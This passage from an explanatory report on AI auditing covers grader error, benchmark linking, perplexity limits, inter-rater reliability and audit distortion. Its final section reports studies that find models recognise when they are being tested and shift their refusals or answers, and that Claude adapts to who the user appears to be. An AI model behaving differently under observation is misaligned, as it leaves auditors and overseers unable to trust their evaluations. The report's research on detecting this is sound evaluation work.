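| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% |
| At least two of the three | 29.5% |
| All three | 22.0% |

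If an auditor had set a limit of 30%, this batch would have failed with GPT-5.2 as the grader and passed with either of the others. Gemini and Claude gave the same verdict on 92.5% of the solutions, but graders can agree and still be wrong, so Ren and colleagues also had people with doctorates in the relevant subjects label 300 solutions. A panel of the three models, in which no model graded its own solutions, matched the experts' labels 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the experts accepted.

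Errors of this size distort comparisons even if the grader treats every model alike. Suppose a grader with those error rates flags 20% of one model's solutions and 40% of another's. If t is the true share of shortcuts, the grader will flag

0.61t + 0.17(1 − t)

Solving for t gives about 7% for the first model and 52% for the second, so the real gap is more than twice the measured gap. The correction works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for both models, and auditors would have to check that against human labels for each model.

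The institutes in the joint exercise had the same trouble when they used two models to judge the fraud and leakage tasks. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually more lenient than the human graders. For example, when an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask the user a question, the human graders failed it for partly complying, but some of the model judges passed it because it had not finished. In Mandarin Chinese, both model judges were stricter than the human graders. An auditor who relied on model judges to compare languages might therefore mistake a difference in grading for a difference in behaviour. Human graders are not a perfect standard either, since they sometimes disagreed about whether an agent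 had done harm.

### Fixed protocols and audit cards

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) advises outside testers to grade every model's answers with the same criteria and the same graders. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. If customers will all use one standard prompt, testers should use it for every model. To find out the most that each model can do, they should look for the prompt that works best for each, because a prompt written for one model may suit another badly.

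Searching for the best prompt creates its own bias. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each prompt. The best of the 20 will score about 59% on average by luck alone. NAAIMES therefore recommends that testers use 70% to 80% of the tasks to tune their prompts and take the reported score only from tasks they have not looked at. It also asks them to keep full logs, number each version of a test, and check automated graders against human judgements.

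The guidance mainly covers capability tests. It gives no detailed advice on testing agents or measuring a model's propensities (how likely it is to behave in a certain way), although safety auditors often need to do both.

Auditors can't make every test identical, but they can tell readers how they ran it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary to accompany test results. An audit card covers six things:

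- who the auditors are
- what they tested
- how they tested it
- what access and resources they had
- how the company chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work

For each of these, the auditors also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. On the card for a test of the coding agent, they might write that they had two weeks, could not turn off the agent's safeguards, allowed 2.5 million tokens per task and were paid by the agent's makers. They would also write when the results expire, for instance when the makers change the underlying model.

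Staufer and colleagues used their template to score 20 reports on advanced AI systems published between 2023 and early 2025. They gave 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers had examined and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. Reporting also varied within companies, as in four Google DeepMind documents whose averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

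These scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the testing was. An auditor who explained why nobody had reviewed the work would get full marks for that topic. A reader of two complete cards could see that one tester allowed 20 times as many tokens as the other, but would still not know what the test scores would have been with equal budgets.

### Linking old tests to new ones

Testers have to replace tests that have become too easy, so later results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. If model A failed 12% of the tasks in an old safety test and model B, a newer model, failed 15% of the tasks in a harder version, those two rates alone don't show which model is safer.

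| | Failed on the old test | Failed on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 18% |
| Model B | Not tested | 15% |

Model A's published failure rate is 12% and model B's is 15%, but B's figure comes from a new, harder test. When the testers run A on that test, it fails 18% of the tasks, so B is the safer of the two on the same tasks. A customer who compares only the published figures will wrongly conclude that A is safer.

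Rerunning the old model is the simplest remedy, though the testers also need enough tasks. If each model attempted a separate sample, they would need about 1,200 tasks per model before a gap between 18% and 15% was statistically significant. They could often use fewer by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the results task by task.

Sometimes the old model is no longer available. Testers can prepare for this by keeping some of the old tasks in the new version of the test. If A failed 10% of those tasks before its makers withdrew it and B fails 7% of them now, testers can compare the two models directly. The shared tasks have to stay secret, or a newer model may do well on them just because it saw them in training.

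Testers can also estimate how much harder the new test is by comparing the odds of failing (the share of tasks failed divided by the share passed) for models that have taken both tests. A's odds rose from 12 ÷ 88 = 0.136 on the old test to 18 ÷ 82 = 0.220 on the new one, a factor of 1.61. B's odds on the new test are 15 ÷ 85 = 0.176. Dividing by 1.61 gives estimated odds of 0.110 on the old test, so B would probably have failed about 10% of it.

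Item response theory, a method from educational testing, extends this idea to many tests at once. In its simplest form, it gives every model an ability and every task or test a difficulty, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models whose results link their tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the research group Epoch AI uses the method to combine many tests into a single score for each model, and how Anthropic adopted it when evaluating Claude Mythos Preview.

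The method works well if models that are better at one test tend to be better at the others too. Safety may not follow this pattern. If B is careful with files but careless with passwords, and the new test contains more password tasks, a conversion based on A's results will be wrong for B. In that case, an auditor should link the file tasks and the password tasks separately.

### Whether a safety test measures safety

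A test has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. Safety tests often measure general ability as well. In the joint exercise, an agent could fail a harmless but risky task by leaking data, refusing to do it, or being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. When South Korea's institute tested further models, the larger ones mostly had higher pass rates, but it is unclear how much of the difference was due to safety rather than competence.

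Suppose two agents each receive 100 malicious requests and 100 harmless ones. The first carries out 10 of the malicious requests and mishandles 30 of the harmless ones, so it fails 20% of the test. The second carries out 20 malicious requests and mishandles 5 harmless ones, so it fails 12.5%. The second agent has the better score, although it carries out twice as many malicious requests. Seah and colleagues suggest reporting a separate pass rate for each kind of situation, which would reveal this difference.

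An auditor can check whether a safety test largely measures general ability by comparing many models' scores on it with their scores for general ability. If the two are strongly correlated, a company could present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. The test may still be useful, because some safe behaviour requires ability. For example, an agent has to be fairly capable to notice that an instruction hidden in a web page did not come from its user. Comparing models of similar ability, or one model before and after safety training, is more informative.

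Tests of ability can also measure the wrong thing. On Ren and colleagues' hard science problems, GPT-5.5 got 48.1% of the answers right and Kimi-K3 got 46.9%. When the researchers counted only correct answers that their graders thought the models had reached by a valid method, Kimi-K3 led by 41.7% to 38.0%. Which score is more valid depends on what the auditor wants to claim. The stricter score is better evidence of scientific reasoning, but the original score is more relevant to whether a model might help someone make a poison, because a correct recipe is dangerous even if the model guessed it.

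### One yardstick for every laboratory

If every test depends on its tasks, prompts and graders, laboratories might do better to agree on a measure that needs none of them. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing models by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a vast collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. To measure perplexity, testers give the model a new text and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

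log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, which researchers also call "loss". If a model gave the first token a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A lower value of either measure means better prediction.

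According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on its main evaluation data, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. Each of these seemingly small drops in loss came with large gains in ability.

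Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. One milestone might be a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

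Laboratories would first have to measure perplexity in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. If the first splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.65, and the second appears to have passed a limit that the first is far from reaching. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, provided that both laboratories used the same text and neither had trained on it.

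Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system of limits would need to make up for. He also pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. A company that reached a limit on loss could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and keep making it more capable in other ways.

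Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence of how much a company could gain this way. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading laboratories followed the same pattern, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other methods. Perplexity also takes no account of token budgets. A model that can do 14-hour tasks with a large budget and 2-hour tasks with a small one has the same perplexity in both cases.

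Even a perfect version of the measure would describe capability, not harm. Two companies could start from the same pretrained model, and one could train its copy to refuse requests for help with weapons while the other trained its copy to accept them. Both would have the same pretraining loss. Pachocki's proposal is more modest than measuring safety, since it uses perplexity to decide when developers need better safeguards. An auditor could use a fixed rule to check whether a model had passed 0.70, but someone would still have to judge whether the developer's monitoring was good enough to justify continuing.

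## Whether auditors agree and are right

The main doubt about judgement-based audits is that two people judging the same developer's monitoring may reach different verdicts. Outcome-based audits have this problem to a lesser degree, because people must still agree on which events count as incidents. Researchers measure agreement, which they call inter-rater reliability, by giving several assessors the same evidence and comparing their ratings. Agreement is much easier to measure than accuracy, so most of the evidence is about agreement.

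### Correcting for chance

Suppose two assessors separately check the same 100 security controls at the makers of the coding agent, and pass or fail each one.

| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor passes | 80 | 10 |
| First assessor fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 controls out of 100. But both of them pass most controls, so they would often agree even if neither looked at the evidence. The first passes 90% and the second 85%. If they handed out those passes at random, the share on which they agreed would be

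(0.90 × 0.85) + (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.78

Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By a widely used convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", though the cut-offs are arbitrary. The low kappa in this example reflects a real problem, because both assessors failed only 5 of the 20 controls that at least one of them failed. The company would get two very different lists of things to fix.

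Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the assessors still agreed on 85 controls but each marked about half of all the controls as failures, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. In *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), a researcher and an AI model scored the same 144 answers for correctness. They gave the same score 85% of the time, but nearly all the scores were high and kappa was only 0.30. A statistic less sensitive to lopsided scores came to 0.83. Readers can make sense of such figures only if researchers publish the whole table of agreements.

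When assessors use a scale with several levels, researchers often calculate a weighted kappa, which treats scores of 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 0 and 3. A gap of three levels counts three times as much as a gap of one with linear weights, and nine times as much with quadratic weights.

For numerical ratings, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated:

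ICC = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance between assessors + remaining variance)

Under one common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or above is excellent. Averaging the ratings of k assessors raises it to

k × ICC ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

If a single assessor's ICC is 0.27, the average of three assessors has an ICC of 0.53, and it would take nine to pass 0.75.

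### Doctors judging preventable deaths

Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a well-known study of this kind in 2001. Doctors read the medical records of 111 patients who had died at seven American veterans' hospitals and judged whether better care would have saved them. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the doctors thought that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were "probably or definitely preventable". But they often disagreed about which deaths these were. Even when two reviewers' ratings were averaged, reliability was only 0.34.

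Unreliable ratings can also make a rare problem look common. Suppose that one death in 100 is preventable, and that reviewers recognise it but also wrongly call 5% of the other deaths preventable. They will report a rate of about 6%. Hayward and Hofer adjusted for the variation between reviewers and estimated that, with optimal care, only 0.5% of the patients who died would have survived for three months or more in good cognitive health.

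A critic writing for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) suspected that many of the reviewers wanted to show that medical errors were less deadly than people were saying, but was impressed that their 6% was so close to the 8% in an earlier study. But similar percentages don't show that reviewers can identify the right deaths. Two reviewers could each pick 6 deaths out of 100 and have only one in common, which would give them identical rates but a kappa of 0.11.

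Doctors agree more about what happened than about whether anyone could have prevented it. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee reviewed the same deaths twice. The reliability of its judgements was good for whether medical care had harmed the patient, but only fair for whether the harm was preventable. AI auditors might likewise agree that an agent deleted a customer's database but disagree about whether a reasonable safeguard would have stopped it.

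### Thirty-one standards or a thousand rules

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States and found evidence that giving assessors more precise rules does not solve this problem.

In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, which covered matters such as residents' dignity and a "homelike environment". The Braithwaites expected inspectors to rate them inconsistently. To test this, they sent an experienced nurse into each of about 50 homes at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team did not discuss their findings until both had rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The nurse and the team gave the same rating in 88% of homes on "homelike environment", which had looked especially vague. The reliability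 of the total scores was 0.93.

American nursing-home inspectors had over 500 federal standards to check by 1986, and with state rules many were checking more than a thousand. In Wisconsin, state and federal inspectors visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and cited 437 deficiencies between them, but agreed on only 8%. In Tennessee, a second team arrived a day after the first and cited only 25% of the regulations the first had cited. A better study put both teams in the home at the same time, and they agreed on 58% of the deficiencies.

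The Braithwaites watched more than 100 inspections in the two countries to find out why. American inspectors could not check a thousand rules in one visit, so they formed a general view of a home's problems and then looked for rules to cite. One asked colleagues, "What will we call it? How about 1220 A?" Inspectors could cite the same problem under one rule, three rules or none. An Australian team had 31 standards, so it could discuss the evidence on each in turn, and it had to explain every rating to the home's managers.

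Detailed instructions also took time to follow. American inspectors had to interview residents from a long form. Often they ran out of time or the resident grew tired, so they asked the early questions properly and skipped or fudged the later ones. Australian inspectors could follow up whatever worried them and did not have to work from a random sample of residents.

The Braithwaites also thought that asking about residents' experience made ratings more consistent. Two inspectors may never agree on what good food is, but they can agree on whether the residents like the food. A focus on residents also helps when a rule makes no sense. An inspector in Chicago found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which broke the regulations. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either would have upset them, so the inspector let it pass but warned that a colleague might not.

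The gap between the countries is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because they measure different things. The assessors in the example of 100 controls agree on 85% of their ratings but on only 25% of the failures that either one found. The Braithwaites partly answer this objection by pointing out that failures were common in Australia and that the nurse and the team agreed on them as often as on passes. But the nurse and the team always came from the same state, and the Braithwaites accept that ratings were much less consistent between states. American inspections were also often days or weeks apart.

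*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), based on interviews with people who certify software, argues instead that more specific instructions make evaluators more consistent. However, it relies on what people in the industry believe and did not measure agreement. The interviewees also credited joint training and yearly workshops, which fits the Australian experience, where 93% of directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. The number of criteria may also matter, since professionals in Wisconsin who rated homes on only 11 criteria reached a reliability of 0.78.

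### Experts judging AI systems

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales and practising together. Each then separately rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, likely harm and how clearly the model stated its limits, without knowing which model had written it.

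The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the factor. The psychiatrists disagreed especially strongly on dangerous subjects. When an answer might encourage suicide or reinforce hallucinations, a psychiatrist's rating was on average 0.60 points away from the mean of the three, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. These distances are not enormous on a five-point scale, and the ICC would probably have been higher if the answers had varied more in quality. But the ICC is still low enough that an auditor should not rely on one psychiatrist to judge which of two answers is safer.

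Overall verdicts on AI products can be just as inconsistent. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts audited 75 "skills", packages of instructions that an AI agent can load to help with medical research. They agreed on the rank of only 37% of the skills and were more than one rank apart on a quarter. The weighted kappa was 0.27.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) got better agreement by listing the files that assessors could use as evidence for each security control. Two assessors scored 15 controls from 0 to 3 in each of two open-source AI projects. They gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases and were within one level in 29. Kappa was 0.41 without weights, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights, so agreement can look mediocre or good depending on the weighting. With only 30 pairs of scores, the 95% interval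 for unweighted kappa runs from about 0.15 to 0.67.

The two assessors disagreed most about one project's vulnerability scanning, which one scored 0 and the other 2. Huang and colleagues explain that assessors tended to differ when a document described a practice but no file proved that the project enforced it. The assessors settled disagreements by reviewing the files again together, and kept the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous.

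Specialists also disagree about AI safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals that an AI model had written. They estimate that, when choosing the better of two proposals, human researchers would agree with the study's final answers 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best AI model. Since a coin toss would agree half the time, 77% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54.

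That 77% applies to 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers found relatively easy. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Across all the initial ratings of proposals on the same question, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Auditors would normally have much longer, so they might agree more often.

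### When assessors agree but are wrong

If two assessors disagree about whether a control passes, one of them must be wrong. In the example of 100 controls, the 15 disagreements mean they made at least 15 mistakes in 200 judgements, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 92.5%. It could be far lower, because both could be wrong about controls they agree on. Agreement therefore doesn't prove that assessors are right. The Braithwaites compare this to a ruler marked as 12 inches but really 13 inches long, which gives the same wrong measurement every time.

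Assessors are likely to share mistakes if they have the same training, see the same misleading evidence or find the same cases difficult. For example, NRC staff mostly agreed that Davis-Besse was a well-run plant. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance, so psychiatrists who agree about a patient's risk could still all be wrong.

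To measure accuracy directly, researchers need cases with known answers, such as faults planted for the auditors to find.

#### Correlated AI judges

Shared mistakes are a particular worry when AI models act as the assessors. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used several judging prompts to sort models' responses into categories such as refusing, complying and helping safely. The automated labels agreed well with one another (average kappa 0.75). A person then labelled 105 of the responses. The final automated labels matched 18 of the 21 that this person called refusals, but only 5 of the 27 that the person called safe help. This mismatch could not be seen from the high kappa between the automated labels. The person may have been wrong, since they were the only human rater and could not see the user's original message.

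*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared two human raters, a non-expert and a professional team, with several models on 90 items drawn from scientific abstracts. The two human raters had a kappa of only 0.17, while two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60. Every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a human rater. The models agreed with the professional team about as closely as the non-expert did, but using their agreement with each other to estimate their accuracy would have produced a large overestimate.

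Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for how much a panel of similar judges is worth. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven families of models carried roughly two independent votes. By the formula, that means a correlation of about 0.44, and a tenth judge of the same kind would raise the total only from 2.00 to 2.03. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of faults. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same fault 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.44, it would happen about 5% of the time.

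An auditor would usually gain more from a different kind of check, such as human review, than from another model. But people and models can also miss the same faults, because some are hard for anyone to notice.

### What structure adds

Supporters of structured judgement hope that set questions, separate ratings and records of past accuracy will make experts more consistent and more accurate. The evidence is better for consistency than for accuracy.

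#### Rubrics

Assessors agree most when they answer narrow questions. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), two experts checked models' answers about robot safety against specific yes-or-no points, such as whether the model had identified the source of the risk. Their kappa was between 0.97 and 1.00 before any discussion. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether responses contained a particular violation, and pairs of them agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. AI judges showed the same pattern in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), where two models agreed most on the most concrete of four criteria and least on the most holistic. The studies used different tasks, so the questions can't account for all the differences between their figures.

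Narrow questions may also leave out the most important evidence. The Braithwaites describe a trial in New York in which inspectors were supposed to judge the treatment of bedsores from patients' charts. One inspector also watched staff treat a patient, and found that the care was inadequate and the sore was getting worse. The trial's evaluators considered that the inspector had departed from the instructions and so made the ratings less reliable. Similarly, two AI auditors who check only whether a company has a written plan for incidents would agree with each other without learning whether the plan works.

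A short rubric with a final open question would reduce this risk. Assessors could rate the listed items and then describe anything serious that the items do not cover. The auditor would combine the ratings by a fixed formula, which Meehl and Grove's findings support.

#### Separate ratings before discussion

In many methods of consulting experts, each expert first answers alone. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed, experts answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their answers. A newer method called IDEA adds a discussion between the two private answers. Answering alone first prevents a senior or confident colleague from influencing everyone's first opinion, and it gives the researchers a record of what each person thought.

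Discussion can correct oversights. When the Australian nurses and inspectors discussed their findings, the reliability of their total scores rose from 0.93 to 0.96, often because one side had missed something. But people who have just talked to each other tend to agree more, whether or not they are right.

Baig and colleagues used a stricter test. After pairs of researchers had discussed the proposals and revised their scores, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of two researchers from a different pair. Agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% after them. Among ratings made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure comes from only about 70 comparisons, so chance could easily explain the rise.

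Questions with known answers provide better evidence of accuracy. Joaquín Navajas and colleagues (2018) had more than 5,000 people estimate facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was closer to the truth than the average of all the individual answers. The groups worked separately, so one group's mistake could not spread to the others. An auditor could copy this by having two or three small teams reach separate verdicts before they meet. But estimating the risk from a new AI model is much harder than estimating the height of a tower.

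#### Weighting experts by past accuracy

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Analysts have used it for risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Each expert answers the questions of interest along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For every question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

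The analyst then calculates two scores from the test questions. The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated probabilities. If an expert gives 20 such ranges, about 18 should contain the truth. An expert with only 10 that do is badly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that poorly less than once in 100,000 attempts. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because a range like "between zero and a billion" can contain the truth without being useful. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration is too poor.

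Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed 33 professional studies that used the method. Weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in 32 of the studies, but this comparison used the same questions that set the weights. When Colson and Cooke held back some of the test questions, the advantage was smaller but remained. Robert Clemen (2008) had earlier found no clear advantage on held-back questions. The method therefore probably helps, but by less than the results on the original questions suggest.

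To test reviewers' judgement by scoring their predictions, AI auditors would need test questions similar to the ones they care about. They could ask reviewers to predict how many files a coding agent will wrongly delete next quarter, or how often a new model will attack outsiders in a test, then score the predictions a few months later. Nobody could score predictions about catastrophes that way, and a reviewer who predicts deleted files well may have no special insight into whether a model could escape human control. Reviewers would also have to give numbers instead of verdicts such as "very unlikely".

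### Disagreement about values

All these methods treat disagreement as a fault to reduce. Jafari and colleagues argue that some disagreement reflects different values, and that averaging the ratings hides this. When they interviewed the psychiatrists, each described a consistent approach. One cared most about whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would put people off seeking help, and the third stressed how much users' cultures and circumstances vary.

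The psychiatrists disagreed most sharply about how clearly a model should state its limits. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, because a high mark required the model to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the first rated 4. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

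Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before they begin, and that researchers publish the ratings separately for each approach instead of merging them. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for more caution or closer human review. They doubt that longer training would help, because it might just push experts to conform.

The evidence comes from only three psychiatrists, who explained their reasoning after giving the ratings. Better questions might remove some of the disagreement. For example, all three could probably agree on whether an answer says it comes from an AI. They would then disagree only about whether it must say so, and whoever writes the audit's criteria can decide that in advance.

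Auditors need to find out why they disagree, because different causes have different remedies. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. About a third arose because someone had misread a proposal, found the text confusing or did not know of earlier work. More time and care could fix these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work, which later results could settle. A further 21% came from giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. No result would settle these disagreements, so a report should show them. Auditors can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reasons for it, which the verdict alone would not show. METR, for example, accepted Anthropic's rating of "low" on different grounds.

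A regulator who receives three opinions also needs a rule for combining them into a decision, such as letting any one reviewer block a release or requiring a majority. Suppose each reviewer wrongly fails 10% of safe products and wrongly passes 20% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent.

| | Safe products blocked | Dangerous products released |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can block | 27% | 0.8% |
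| A majority must block | 2.8% | 10.4% |

The reviewers are equally accurate in both rows. A regulator choosing between the rules is deciding how many safe products to hold back to stop one dangerous one, and can't settle that by measuring how much the reviewers agree. If the reviewers make the same mistakes, both rules will also let through more of the dangerous products than the table shows.

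## How companies and models distort each kind of audit

Reviewers who make honest mistakes may be too strict or too lenient, but when a company's sales or an auditor's next contract depends on the verdict, the mistakes tend to favour the company. Counting incidents does not remove this bias, because the company usually keeps the records. An AI model may also behave differently when someone is testing it.

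### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. His example came from monetary policy, where the money supply had seemed to follow incomes and interest rates steadily until the authorities tried to use it to guide policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

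A measure can remain informative even when a company wants to improve it. Waymo wants a low crash rate, for example, but its cars crash on public streets and other people report many of the crashes. A measure fails when people can improve it more easily than they can reduce the harm. In an audit of an AI system, this can happen because staff change what they report, the system behaves well only under test, or the developer trains the system on the measure itself.

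### Unreported injuries

Walter Cardin was a safety manager for the Shaw Group, a contractor that did maintenance and construction at three American nuclear plants. The plants' owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, paid Shaw bonuses for keeping injuries low. According to the US Department of Justice, Cardin left out or misclassified more than 80 injuries between 2004 and 2006, including broken bones and torn ligaments, and Shaw collected over $2.5 million in bonuses. In 2013 a judge sentenced Cardin to six and a half years in prison. Shaw had already paid $6.2 million to settle the government's claims.

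Few cases are so blatant, but milder pressure is common. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. More than a third said that employers or workers had pressed them to give an injury less treatment than it needed so that the employer would not have to record it. A bonus can therefore harm injured workers as well as distort the injury rate.

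An AI company that tied its engineers' bonuses to the limit of two incidents per million sessions would create the same temptation, because an engineer would benefit from deciding that a user had probably wanted the deleted file gone. An auditor can look for missing incidents in records that staff keep for other purposes, such as complaints and refunds. If 40 customers complained about lost files in a month for which the company reported five incidents, the auditor would have good reason to search the logs again.

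### Good behaviour only under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. The laboratory readings were accurate but did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them in ordinary traffic. One Volkswagen model emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another up to 20 times. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

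An AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software on purpose. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that a study by the research programme MATS and Apollo Research found leading models surprisingly good at this across 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Recognising a test does harm only if the model also changes its behaviour. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* reports that, in 32,000 runs of six models, whether a prompt looked like a test or like real use predicted how often the models refused. The wording of the prompt predicted these shifts better than anything the models wrote about being tested.

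#### Who seems to be asking

*User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, measured a related effect, in which models adapt to the person they appear to be talking to. The researchers drew up 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They put each user's email address and a short note about their job where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could read them.

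Claude then did four tasks unrelated to the user's identity. It chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded answers from 1 to 10, and responded to borderline harmful requests. Claude did 100 items for each identity in each set-up.

With the well-known AI people, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving a hard problem was 1.5 percentage points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. It also reasoned before answering more often, with an increase of 10 percentage points on the borderline requests. The invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer's name alone had some effect.

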